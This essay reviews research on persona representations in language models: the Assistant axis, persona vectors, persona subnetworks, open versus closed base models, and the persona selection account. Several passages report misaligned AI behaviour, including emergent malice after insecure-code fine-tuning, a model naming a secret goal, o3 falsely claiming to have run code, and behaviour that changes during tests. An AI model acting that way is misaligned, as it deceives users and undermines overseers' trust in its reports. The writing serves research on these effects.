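The design accounts for some of the striking agreement between the models. All three got the same roles, prompts and questions. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the list of roles, which includes many ghosts, monsters and other beings unlike an assistant. PCA can only find differences in its input, so a list of 275 office jobs would probably have given a different first component.

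The researchers also included vectors from answers in which the model still identified as an AI. Many roles therefore have two vectors, one containing more of the Assistant than the other, so a component that measures how much of the Assistant is left may partly reflect the choice to include both. The map also describes characters as played by instruct models, for which switching between the Assistant and other roles may be a bigger change than for a base model.

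### Looking for the map in base models

Lu and colleagues tested whether Gemma's base model has the same map by having it read the instruct model's role-play. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model. The vectors for individual roles were above 0.99. (The appendix lists the roles at the ends of each component for both models, but its "base" lists repeat those that the main text gives for the instruct model, so the labels may be swapped.)

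The similarity of 0.99 means less if the vectors still included what all texts have in common. For example, the vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) could represent two roles, with the first number shared by every text and the second describing the role. Their cosine similarity is 399/401, or about 0.995, although the roles are opposites. The components don't have this problem, because the researchers subtracted the average role vector before computing them.

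The similar components show that the base model distinguishes text in a ghost's voice from text in a consultant's voice in much the same way as the instruct model does. A model needs to tell these styles apart to predict text well. But both models were given the same text, so some of the similarity comes from the text itself. The experiment also doesn't show whether the difference between the Assistant and all other characters would still be the largest if the base model wrote the characters itself.

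Lu and colleagues took the Assistant axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the matching base models, and had those models continue openings such as "My job is to." When steered toward the Assistant, the base models wrote more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals, and far fewer with a spiritual or religious purpose.

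The speakers described themselves as more agreeable, using words such as friendly, kind and helpful more often. Gemma's speakers also described themselves as less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's as less creative and less curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

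This is better evidence than the map, because the base model writes the text itself and the axis causes the change. But the axis comes from instruct models, which wrote their assistant answers in sober, organized prose and many of their other roles in theatrical prose, so it may partly represent writing style. Steering toward sober prose after "My job is to" would also produce more consultants and fewer mystics. Steering the base model toward sober prose with a vector unrelated to assistants would show how much of the effect comes from style.

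### Selection or construction

In the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines a character that the base model could already simulate. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think their results support this account. The results show that OLMo-3 had directions for traits before post-training and that these directions still worked afterwards, but a model can also use existing directions to build a new character.

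Suppose a model places every speaker on two scales from −1 to 1, one for warmth and one for formality. Its pretraining data contain warm, informal friends at (1, −1) and cold, formal officials at (−1, 1), but nobody who is both warm and formal. Post-training creates an assistant at (1, 1). Both directions come from pretraining, and steering along either still works in the finished model, but the pretraining data had no character at (1, 1) for post-training to select. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the Assistant as a particular configuration of traits formed in pretraining, and the assistant in this example would also fit that description.

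Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that is recognizable across contexts, while a persona vector represents only a trait. They distinguish three hypotheses: that such vectors exist, that they together form a space, and that this space has stable regions. The selection account depends on something like the third hypothesis being true of base models, but the OLMo experiments test only the first.

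The best-known argument that a model contains characters before anyone trains it to play them comes from experiments with narrow fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tuned models on one kind of bad behavior, such as answering a coding question with a command that deletes files. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and in one case said they would invite Hitler to dinner. Training on file deletion can't plausibly have taught a model whom to invite, so it must already have been able to produce the malicious answers, and a shift along the evil direction made them likely.

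This is a strong argument that the evil character existed before the fine-tuning. But some of the best-known experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already post-trained, so they don't show whether the base model had the character in the same form. Running the same fine-tuning on a base model and on the instruct model made from it would help answer this, especially at several OLMo-3 checkpoints.

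Vectors might also transfer simply because post-training usually changes the weights much less than pretraining did. Directions for French or for legal language probably transfer too, and that wouldn't be evidence that post-training selected a French persona. Transfer would be stronger evidence of persona selection if persona vectors transferred better than vectors for ordinary properties of text.

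To test the selection account more directly, a researcher could sample many characters from the base model, including AI assistants that the prompt introduces but doesn't describe, and compute the average activation for each. The researcher would then run the base model on ordinary replies by the finished Assistant and compute their average activation too. If it fell among the averages for the helpful characters the base model already writes, selection would be a good description. If it fell far outside all of them, post-training would have built much of the Assistant's character.

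### Personas as parts of the network

Another way to look for personas is to delete weights. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026), Ye, Wang and colleagues give a model a small set of examples of a persona and keep only the weights that matter most for those examples. The remaining weights form a smaller network, or subnetwork, which they claim expresses the persona without any training.

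In the simplest version, the importance of a weight is its size times the average size of the input it receives when the model reads the examples:

importance = |w| × average |input|

A weight of 0.5 with an average input of 4 scores 2.0, and a weight of 1.5 with an average input of 1 scores 1.5, so the smaller weight is more important for this persona. The researchers rank the weights that feed each output and set the lowest-scoring ones to zero, up to 80% of them in some experiments. A second method adjusts the scores for how much each input varies. Contrastive versions of both methods also use examples of the opposite persona, and assign each important weight to one of the two personas.

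Ye and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B on one trait, wealth-seeking. The score is the percentage of questions on which the pruned model chose the answer that fits the persona:

| Pruning method | Base | Instruction-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Adjusted | 58.5 | 59.0 | 0.5 |
| Simple, contrastive | 66.0 | 70.5 | 4.5 |
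| Adjusted, contrastive | 64.5 | 65.0 | 0.5 |

The instruction-tuned model scored higher in every row, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its personas are more clearly separated. They explain this by arguing that instruction tuning mostly stabilizes the surface of a model's output and leaves the deeper pathways for personas largely intact.

The differences are too small to support much of an explanation. All the scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 questions. If there were 200, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so even the largest difference could be chance. The scores are also low for a choice between two answers, where guessing gives 50%. An instruction-tuned model may also be better at answering questions in a fixed format, which would raise its score without any change in its personas.

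Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that post-training removes every persona except the Assistant, because wealth-seeking didn't appear harder to find in the instruction-tuned model. The OLMo-3 results are also evidence against it, since the harmful traits became weaker after DPO but didn't disappear.

Ye and colleagues also try to show that the subnetworks cause the behavior. They pruned Llama 3 8B to match one type from the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire, then restored the deleted weights one layer at a time. Restoring one early layer nearly reversed the answers on one of the four scales, from 15–4 to 6–13. Restoring an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, changed little. This suggests that particular layers matter for the answers. However, a questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Myers–Briggs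 isn't a validated test.

Their claim that the model already contained these personas is harder to accept. Pruning involves no training in the usual sense, but it uses examples of the persona to choose which of billions of weights to delete. This fits the model to data, even though it changes weights only by setting them to zero. If the method also produced a working subnetwork for an invented persona that no training text describes, finding one for a wealth-seeking persona would be poor evidence that pretraining had put it there.

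## How far open base models trail closed frontier models

A base model with 8 billion parameters can be a good place to look for persona directions and still be a poor guide to what the base model behind a 2026 assistant can do. Discussions of open and closed AI often mix up three distances:

- The assistant gap is the distance between the best open-weight assistant and the best closed one.
- The base gap is the distance between the best open base model and the best closed base model.
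- The research gap is the distance between the base models that persona researchers use and the closed frontier.

Almost every published figure is for the assistant gap. The research gap is much wider, and outsiders can only estimate the base gap.

### The assistant gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it found that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart.

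The four-month estimate comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. It recomputed the index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as matching an older closed leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the reruns. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 with a score of 151.6. The best closed score had been about 150 until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so judged by score alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released.

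Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't easily train on. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum analysis, estimates the lag separately for public and private benchmarks. It uses 17 benchmarks, sets score thresholds mostly 5 percentage points apart on each, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

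Some of that difference may be an artifact of testing. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own servers, and other hosts sometimes run the models less well, which can lower their scores. OpenAI also had access to one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which could make the closed models look further ahead than they are.

Other readings from 2026 fall mostly in the same range:

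- The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found a lag of 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks in July, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.
- Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated 4.4 months in September from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (September) and 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity (October).

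The lag depends on the skill, and none of these figures measures how well a model writes a character. Nathan Lambert, who works on the OLMo models, argues in his newsletter Interconnects that an average can hide a dramatic difference on a single test. An open model that is four months behind on an index of mostly technical tests could match the frontier at imitating a diarist or be years behind it.

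### Why assistant scores leave the base gap open

All of these scores are for assistants, and assistants built from the same base model can differ widely in ability. DeepSeek built four from the DeepSeek-V3 base. The first, a chat model from December 2024, scored 133.1 on the ECI. Its March 2025 update scored 137.2, the reasoning model R1 scored 139.9, and R1's May 2025 update scored 142.2. Better post-training therefore added 9 points, which is more than the gap Epoch measured between open and closed assistants.

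A closed company could therefore be four months ahead with a base model no better than DeepSeek's, if its post-training is better. But the gap between base models could also be wider than the gap between assistants, because developers can train a model on a stronger assistant's replies. DeepSeek did this when it trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's output. If an open developer trains its assistant on a closed assistant's replies, the assistant moves closer to the frontier without any change to the base model.

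The ECI doesn't distinguish these cases. Epoch lists the base and chat versions of DeepSeek-V3 in separate rows but gives both the same score, so the base model has no score of its own.

A company could publish a fair comparison without releasing any weights. It would take a large sample of text newer than either model's training data and report how well its base model predicts that text, in bits per byte:

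bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

B is the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the values comparable across models with different tokenizers. A lower value means better prediction. Anyone could then compute the same number for an open base model. Closed developers rarely publish base-model scores of any kind, although DeepSeek publishes them for its own models.

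### What training compute suggests

The next best evidence is training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Other things being equal, more pretraining compute makes a model better at predicting text. The table gives Epoch's compute estimates and, where available, the ECI score of the model or its assistant version.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B | ECI |
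|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 13 times | 147.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 10 times | 137.7 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 1.7 times | 150.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Confident | 1 | 129.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 0.55 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 0.26 | None yet |
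| Llama 3 70B | Open | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 0.21 | 122.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 0.09 | 133.1 |
| code-davinci-002 | Closed | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Speculative | 0.07 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 0.03 | 115.5 |

The largest training compute estimates for closed models, those for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, are 10 to 13 times the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4.5 is the better comparison because Epoch is more confident in that estimate, and because some of Grok 4's compute may have gone into reinforcement learning, which happens after the base model is trained.

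A compute ratio of 10 may understate the gap, because training methods and data improve. DeepSeek-V3's assistant scored 4 points higher than the 405B's with less than a tenth of the compute, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. If the compute needed for a given result halves each year, a model trained in mid-2026, two years after the 405B, with ten times its compute would match one trained with 10 × 2² = 40 times its compute using the 405B's methods and data.

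However, the base models behind current assistants may not be that large. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 scores 12 points higher. Epoch's May table gives no compute estimates for closed models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The compute gap between open and closed base models could therefore be modest or a factor of dozens.

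The 405B used far more training compute than any other open base model discussed so far, and about four times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest 2026 model among them. It still may not be the better simulator, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on newer data and probably with better methods. Nobody seems to have compared the two at writing characters.

### The research gap

Persona researchers mostly don't use the largest open models anyway. These are the base models in twelve of the studies described so far, by total parameters:

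| Study | Main subject | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Loss of diversity | 7B |
| Naous and colleagues | Simulated users | 1B, 8B |
| Jang and colleagues | Sampling from distributions | 7B to 8B |
| *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* | Keeping to a persona | 7B, 8B |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Persona vectors | 7B, 8B |
| Kissane and colleagues | Refusals | 0.5B to 12B |
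| Ye and colleagues | Persona subnetworks | 13B |
| Kang and colleagues | Simulated speakers | 7B to 24B |
| Lu and colleagues | The Assistant Axis | 27B, 70B |
| West and Potts | Randomness and creativity | 8B, 70B |
| Moon and colleagues | Survey respondents | 70B, 141B |
| Milička and colleagues | Writing style | 405B |

Eight of the twelve papers used no base model with more than 24 billion parameters. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 320 times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 8B and about 48 times as much as Llama 3 70B.

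The gap in ECI scores is just as wide. The best closed model in Epoch's May table, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 115.5, which is 44 points lower and more than five times the gap between the best open and closed assistants. GPT-4 had passed that score by March 2023, so the 8B model trailed the frontier by more than three years. The 70B Llama models were roughly level with the original GPT-4. These are again scores for assistants, so they show only roughly how far apart the base models are.

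Hardware explains much of the gap. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points behind. A university group with one GPU has to choose from the last category, and only from models with a public base version.

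The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks how far each open model trails the closed ones on its release day. The lags are mostly 2 to 6 months, according to a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. After release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. For example, a closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and by December 3, 2026, that closed model was 93 days old.

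The lag grows for a researcher who keeps using the same checkpoint. In Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, which dates the lag from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on May 13. As of December 2026, GPT-4o is more than two and a half years old. The size of the lag also depends heavily on the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* found that GPT-4 was already more than a year old when the 405B matched it on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

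### The one public comparison of closed base models

The research gap matters only if better base models are also better simulators. The closest thing to a direct test at large scale is the forum thread *Impressions from base GPT-4*, in which Janus compared base GPT-4 with code-davinci-002. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 used about eight times as much training compute as code-davinci-002, a jump similar to the one from the 405B to GPT-4.5.

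Janus found the GPT-4 base model clearly more intelligent. It wrote much less nonsense on technical subjects, and often every branch Janus generated was usable, so Janus chose between them mostly to steer the direction of the text. The model also imitated Janus's voice and views well, but the voice drifted when Janus stopped selecting for it.

This is informal evidence from one very experienced user, in a community that already expected larger models to be better simulators. Janus knew which model was writing, chose the branches, and couldn't yet share the outputs for readers to judge. Still, it is plausible that the larger model knew more and made fewer mistakes but still needed some human help to keep a voice steady.

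### Which simulator abilities depend on scale

**Inferring an author from a short text.** A base model infers the author from evidence that accumulates token by token. If the text favors author A over author B by an average of δ in log-probability per token, as the model judges it, then after n tokens the odds have moved by a factor of

exp(n · δ)

A better model captures more of the difference between two writers, so its δ is larger. A model with δ = 0.01 needs about 460 tokens to move from even odds to 100 to 1, while a model with δ = 0.05 needs about 92. Both will identify the right sort of person when the prompt contains a long life story, but only the better model will do so from a two-line message.

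The results of Kang and colleagues fit this, although they didn't set out to test it. They argue that a short sample of someone's dialogue can be enough to make a base model continue as that person. On real Reddit replies, Qwen2.5's base model had a perplexity of 14.7 at 7 billion parameters and 12.9 at 14 billion. The difference compounds with each token, so for a 30-token reply at these averages, the larger model gives the real words a probability (14.7 / 12.9)³⁰ ≈ 50 times as high.

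The MAUVE score for the whole collection of replies hardly changed between the two models, so the smaller one was about as good at producing a realistic crowd of Reddit users. The larger model was better at predicting what a particular user would say next. Some of that improvement presumably comes from greater topic knowledge, so it doesn't measure author inference alone.

Kang and colleagues warn that base models may lose track of a speaker's state and intentions over long contexts. Their largest model had 24 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether this problem would be limited to small base models or affect larger ones too.

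Small differences between models would matter a lot in long texts, which offer many chances for error. Suppose one model contradicts its character in 1% of 100-token passages, and another does so in 3%. Over 5,000 tokens, the first would avoid any contradiction 61% of the time and the second 22%. A test with 300-word texts would barely distinguish them. To measure the effect of scale, a researcher could state a few facts about a character at the start, have base models of several sizes continue the text for thousands of tokens, and count how often each model contradicts one of those facts.

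The ability to simulate an expert has the most obvious limit, since a model can't write a correct diagnosis it hasn't learned. For example, the later of the two Trinity checkpoints did much better than the earlier one on academic knowledge but not on everyday language. An expert simulated with the earlier checkpoint would probably sound just as fluent but be wrong more often.

That makes small models risky for studies of expert characters. They learn the manner of a cardiologist from relatively little text, and a judge who isn't a cardiologist may give the imitation a perfect score. Such studies should score manner and accuracy separately.

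**Detecting machine-written text.** The same arithmetic applies when one of the possible authors is a language model. As a base model continues a text, its own output, which differs slightly from human writing, fills more and more of its context. A model that is good at telling authors apart should need fewer tokens to detect the difference. It might then start writing about AI or slip into a chatbot's style, where a weaker model would continue the story.

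The simulator view predicts that larger base models will be better at detecting machine-written text, which could matter for long simulations with frontier base models. A researcher could test this by giving the three Llama 3.1 base models a set of passages, half written by humans and half by machines, and adding an opening such as "The author of this text is" after each one. If the probability of words like "computer" or "AI" rises with model size only after the machine-written passages, the larger models are better at detecting them.

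**Being unpredictable.** Scale can also have opposite effects on a base model and its instruct version. In both games that West and Potts tested, the Llama 3.1 base model was harder to beat at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Meta's instruct model was easier to beat at the larger size, even though bigger instruct models do better on ordinary benchmarks. However, the base model's single random numbers were less uniform at 70B. West and Potts ran the 70B models with 8-bit numbers to fit them on their GPUs, so rounding may explain a little of the difference between sizes.

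### Questions that a small model can answer

Some questions don't require a model anywhere near the frontier.

One kind of research question is whether something can happen at all. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed that directions for personality traits can form very early in pretraining, and one 7-billion-parameter model is enough to establish that. The finding would still hold even though a larger model might form them at a different time or in a different way. But a much larger base model may be able to keep up a lie for ten pages even if a 7B model can't.

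Small models also suit questions about training data, because few groups could afford to train even one pair of 70-billion-parameter models that differ only in the text under study. For example, a researcher might ask whether adding a million assistant dialogues late in pretraining makes a model's unnamed speakers more polite. The researcher would compare a model trained with the dialogues to one trained without them, and 1B or 7B models can show a difference if they write coherent speakers.

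Small models also do well at simulating a population with an ordinary range of behavior. The Llama 3.1 8B base, for example, has little room left to improve its MAUVE score on Reddit replies. A researcher who needs thousands of varied, casual messages to test a chatbot gains little from a model fifty times the size, though the larger model would probably help someone predict what a particular customer would write next.

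Small models are also useful for developing a method. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16-bit precision and runs on one GPU, so a researcher can try hundreds of prompts, stop strings and scoring rules in an afternoon. The researcher still needs to check the final prompts on the larger model, because a prompt that confuses a small model may work well on a large one.

For questions in between, it is most useful to run the study at several model sizes. The Llama 3.1 base models at 8B, 70B and 405B come from one developer and one generation, and the largest used about 32 times as much training compute as the smallest. GPT-4.5 used 10 times as much as the 405B model. If an effect is about the same at all three sizes, it is reasonable to expect a similar effect at the next step up in compute. If it doubles from 8B to 70B and again from 70B to 405B, the 8B result is a poor guide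 to the effect in a frontier base model, and even the 405B result is probably too low.

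## Whether findings from open base models hold for closed assistants

A researcher who finds something about the characters in OLMo-3 or Llama, and then applies it to Claude or ChatGPT, relies on three assumptions:

- Models trained to predict similar text learn a similar range of characters.
- Post-training selects and refines one of these characters and doesn't build a new one.
- Both of these remain true of models with far more pretraining and post-training.

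Any of the three could fail without the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Similar text, similar characters

To predict what people write, a model has to learn what people are like. A commenter on the forum copy of the post by Marks and colleagues argued that a model trained on Klingon text would learn the same chemistry as one trained on English, but couldn't predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma. If the data determine the characters, companies that train on much the same web should get much the same characters. In Gemma, Qwen and Llama, 275 roles relate to each other in similar ways, which fits this prediction, although all three models played the roles from the same prompts.

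The assumption is weakest for AI characters, including the Assistant. Marks and colleagues recommend writing stories about AIs that behave admirably and adding them to the pretraining data. They say Anthropic has trained on such data before, in a separate mid-training phase. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the assistant behave worse after post-training, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

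A closed base model may contain AI characters that no open base model has, because its developer put them there. Human characters, such as a retired customs officer, are probably much the same in both.

### The persona selection model and its evidence

The assumption about post-training is the central claim of the persona selection model. In its formal version, given earlier, each training reply shifts probability toward the characters who would have written it. On this view, researchers can predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant, as the language model represents it, would do, and can predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of person would give that reply.

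The second rule explains some odd experimental results. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use outdated bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and in one case claimed that the United States has 38 states. This fits the rule because someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in that century. The rule also explains why a model trained on insecure code doesn't become broadly malicious if the training prompts ask for it. Writing the code on request suggests obedience rather than the malice it would suggest if nobody had asked.

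A model can learn a behavior from descriptions of it, without examples. Researchers trained one model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any German replies. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German.

The behavioral evidence consists of things that a person or a fictional AI would say but that developers had no obvious reason to reward. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

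The interpretability evidence mostly comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Claude Opus 4.5, one feature is active both when the model withholds information and when it reads stories about characters who hide their feelings. The table sorts the main observations by model.

| Observation | Models | Weights | Base-model comparison in the post |
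|---|---|---|---|
| Training on bad code activates a "toxic persona" feature and makes answers malicious | GPT-4o | Closed | No |
| A model adds type hints to code during tests after reading that it does so | Llama Nemotron | Open | No |
| Assistants describe themselves as human or express panic | Claude models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | No |
| An assistant names paperclips as its secret goal | Claude Opus 4 | Closed | No |
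| The same features respond to the Assistant and to characters in stories | Claude 3 Sonnet, 3.5 Haiku and Opus 4.5 | Closed | No |
| One axis separates the Assistant from other characters | Gemma, Qwen and Llama | Open | Yes |
| Features from a base model also fit its post-trained version | Several open models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Both | Yes |

Most of the striking behavior has been observed in closed assistants, while most of the comparisons with a base model use open ones. The persona selection model combines these two kinds of evidence, which is reasonable for a general theory. But combining them requires assuming that open models are a reliable guide to closed ones, so this evidence can't also show that they are.

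An Anthropic experiment described in a comment on *Jan's Shortform* gives some direct evidence from a closed assistant. After researchers trained a model to show certain biases, features that responded to abstract descriptions of those biases also responded to the markers that separate the user's turns from the Assistant's. These features helped cause the biased behavior. The model apparently represented what kind of assistant was about to speak. This supports the idea of an Assistant character, but it doesn't show whether the character came from pretraining.

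*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims direct support for persona selection from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes detected emotional content equally well in base models and in their instruction-tuned versions. This is good evidence that the information is there before post-training, but weaker evidence about the Assistant, because any model that predicts novels well needs to recognize grief. Post-training also changed how the models arranged this information internally, so a direction found in the base model may not fit the assistant exactly.

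### More than a volume control

Knowing that a trait survives post-training isn't enough to predict how strong it will be afterwards. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude from their steering experiments that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume." If post-training scaled every trait by the same factor, outsiders could measure many traits in an open base model, estimate that factor, and predict how strong each trait would be in the assistant.

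*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tests this idea on seven pairs of models from different stages of training. The persona effect *e* is how far a personal attribute changes a model's answers, in log odds. Training changes it by a ratio κ:

e_after ≈ κ · e_before

A ratio κ of 1 means that training left the effect as strong as before. Suppose a persona's occupation shifts an answer by 0.8 before training and its age shifts it by 0.4. If κ is 1.5 for both, the shifts become 1.2 and 0.6, so age still has half the effect of occupation. If κ is 1.5 for occupation but 0.5 for age, the age shift falls to 0.2, a sixth of the occupation shift.

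The results look more like the second case. Across 57 attributes, training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. The changes were partly predictable. In six of the seven pairs, separate ratios for each attribute and task, estimated from 181 questions, predicted the effects on 45 new questions better than one shared ratio did. The evidence was strongest for OLMo-3 and also held for Qwen2.5 on the strictest test.

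This is encouraging for anyone who has both a base model and the assistant trained from it. But nobody outside the company can estimate the ratios for a closed assistant, and the ratios from OLMo-3 may not apply to it.

### The critics

One commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that most of the evidence would have fit the theory whatever the results. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, a supporter could have said that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers, so the model correctly inferred a careless but decent assistant.

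The reply in defense of the post was that the training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness, since about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives everyone full access to a file. The reply also noted that the theory predicts a rise in malice compared with the same model before fine-tuning, not that malice becomes common.

An invented example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious programmers leave this kind of security hole 50% of the time, while others leave it 5% of the time. Seeing one hole raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 0.1% to about 1%. The direction of that change is a real prediction, but its size depends on numbers that nobody wrote down in advance.

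Open base models could supply those numbers. A researcher could describe several characters to the base model before fine-tuning it, measure how probable each description makes the training replies, and rank the characters accordingly. The theory predicts that fine-tuning will most strengthen the characters at the top of that ranking. Publishing the ranking before fine-tuning would answer the objection much better than another explanation after the fact. The critic did concede that the bird names are hard to explain away.

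Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, has a more basic disagreement. He appears to have written a short comment on the post, since a reply calls the commenter Jan. The comment calls the post a nice summary of views from about two years earlier and says the account "does not fit character trained models that well." It gives no argument, but Kulveit published one in April 2026, in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*.

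*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* starts from a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model. It quotes Chalmers as saying that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Lindsey asked what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. If it only plays Kennedy, it's hard to see why it would do something different for the Assistant.

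Kulveit answers that the Assistant fits the model's situation better than Kennedy does. A simulated Kennedy who tries to sign a check or call his wife soon finds that he can't, and he seems to know every major programming language. The Assistant expects users, code interpreters and memory files, and it usually gets them. If a model were told that it is Kennedy and then trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, Kulveit thinks it would be hard to end up with a system that still represents itself as a president in the 1960s.

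Kulveit also discusses "the void," an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that Marks and colleagues cite as an earlier statement of their idea. Kulveit describes the void as a lack of detail in the Assistant's character, which developers can fill in more or less as they like. He accepts this for some traits, such as Claude's name, which had no right answer until Anthropic chose one. But he argues that a model also learns what it is from text about language models, from the results of its actions during reinforcement learning, and perhaps from its own internal states, and that this evidence favors an accurate self-description, whatever the developer writes.

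A commenter on the essay argued that a model can represent its own situation correctly and still write a Kennedy who doesn't understand that situation, as a novelist can. This seems right for a base model. It's less clear for a model undergoing reinforcement learning, because a Kennedy who is baffled by Python will fail the coding tasks, and training will make the model less likely to produce his lines.

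If Kulveit is right, sampling from an open base model will miss whatever the Assistant learns by acting. But assistants that train in similar environments might then resemble each other even if their base models differ. For questions about how an assistant describes itself, an open model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning could be a better substitute than an open base model. His argument is still mostly conceptual, but running the Kennedy experiment on an open model could test it.

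### Anthropic's tests on its own base model

The most useful evidence would come from a developer that gave its closed base model a test that outsiders had also run on open ones. The comparison of features in the table comes close, and its open and closed results agree. Marks and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically also work on its post-trained version, citing three studies from 2024 and Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

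Other studies, however, found features that exist only after post-training. In one of them, these features made up less than 1% of the total but often concerned refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions. Even such a small share could account for much of what makes the Assistant distinctive.

Marks and colleagues also report a coin-flip test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model. In the text, a user offers two tasks and says a coin will decide between them. In one version, heads means a dice problem, which Sonnet likes, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The text stops just before the user reports the result, so the model has to write the user's next word.

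Sonnet wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and tested every pair with heads and tails both ways round, for 50 versions in total. The bias toward the liked task appeared in many of them. The base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

So post-training changed what Sonnet predicts about the world outside the Assistant's own lines. No experiment on the base model alone, open or closed, would have revealed this. The result also counts against the strictest reading of persona selection, in which the network stays a neutral predictor and post-training changes only one character. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may show up in everything the model writes.

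The test may not measure preferences. In the example, the disliked task is also dangerous, and Sonnet avoids some dangerous text in any setting. Given the start of a recipe for anthrax, in a prompt with no user or assistant, it always changed the subject. A model that steers away from harmful passages would avoid "tails" for that reason alone. Offering two harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked, would distinguish between the two explanations. Running that version on OLMo-3's checkpoints would also show when in post-training the bias appears.

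### More training

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and every goal belongs to some character.

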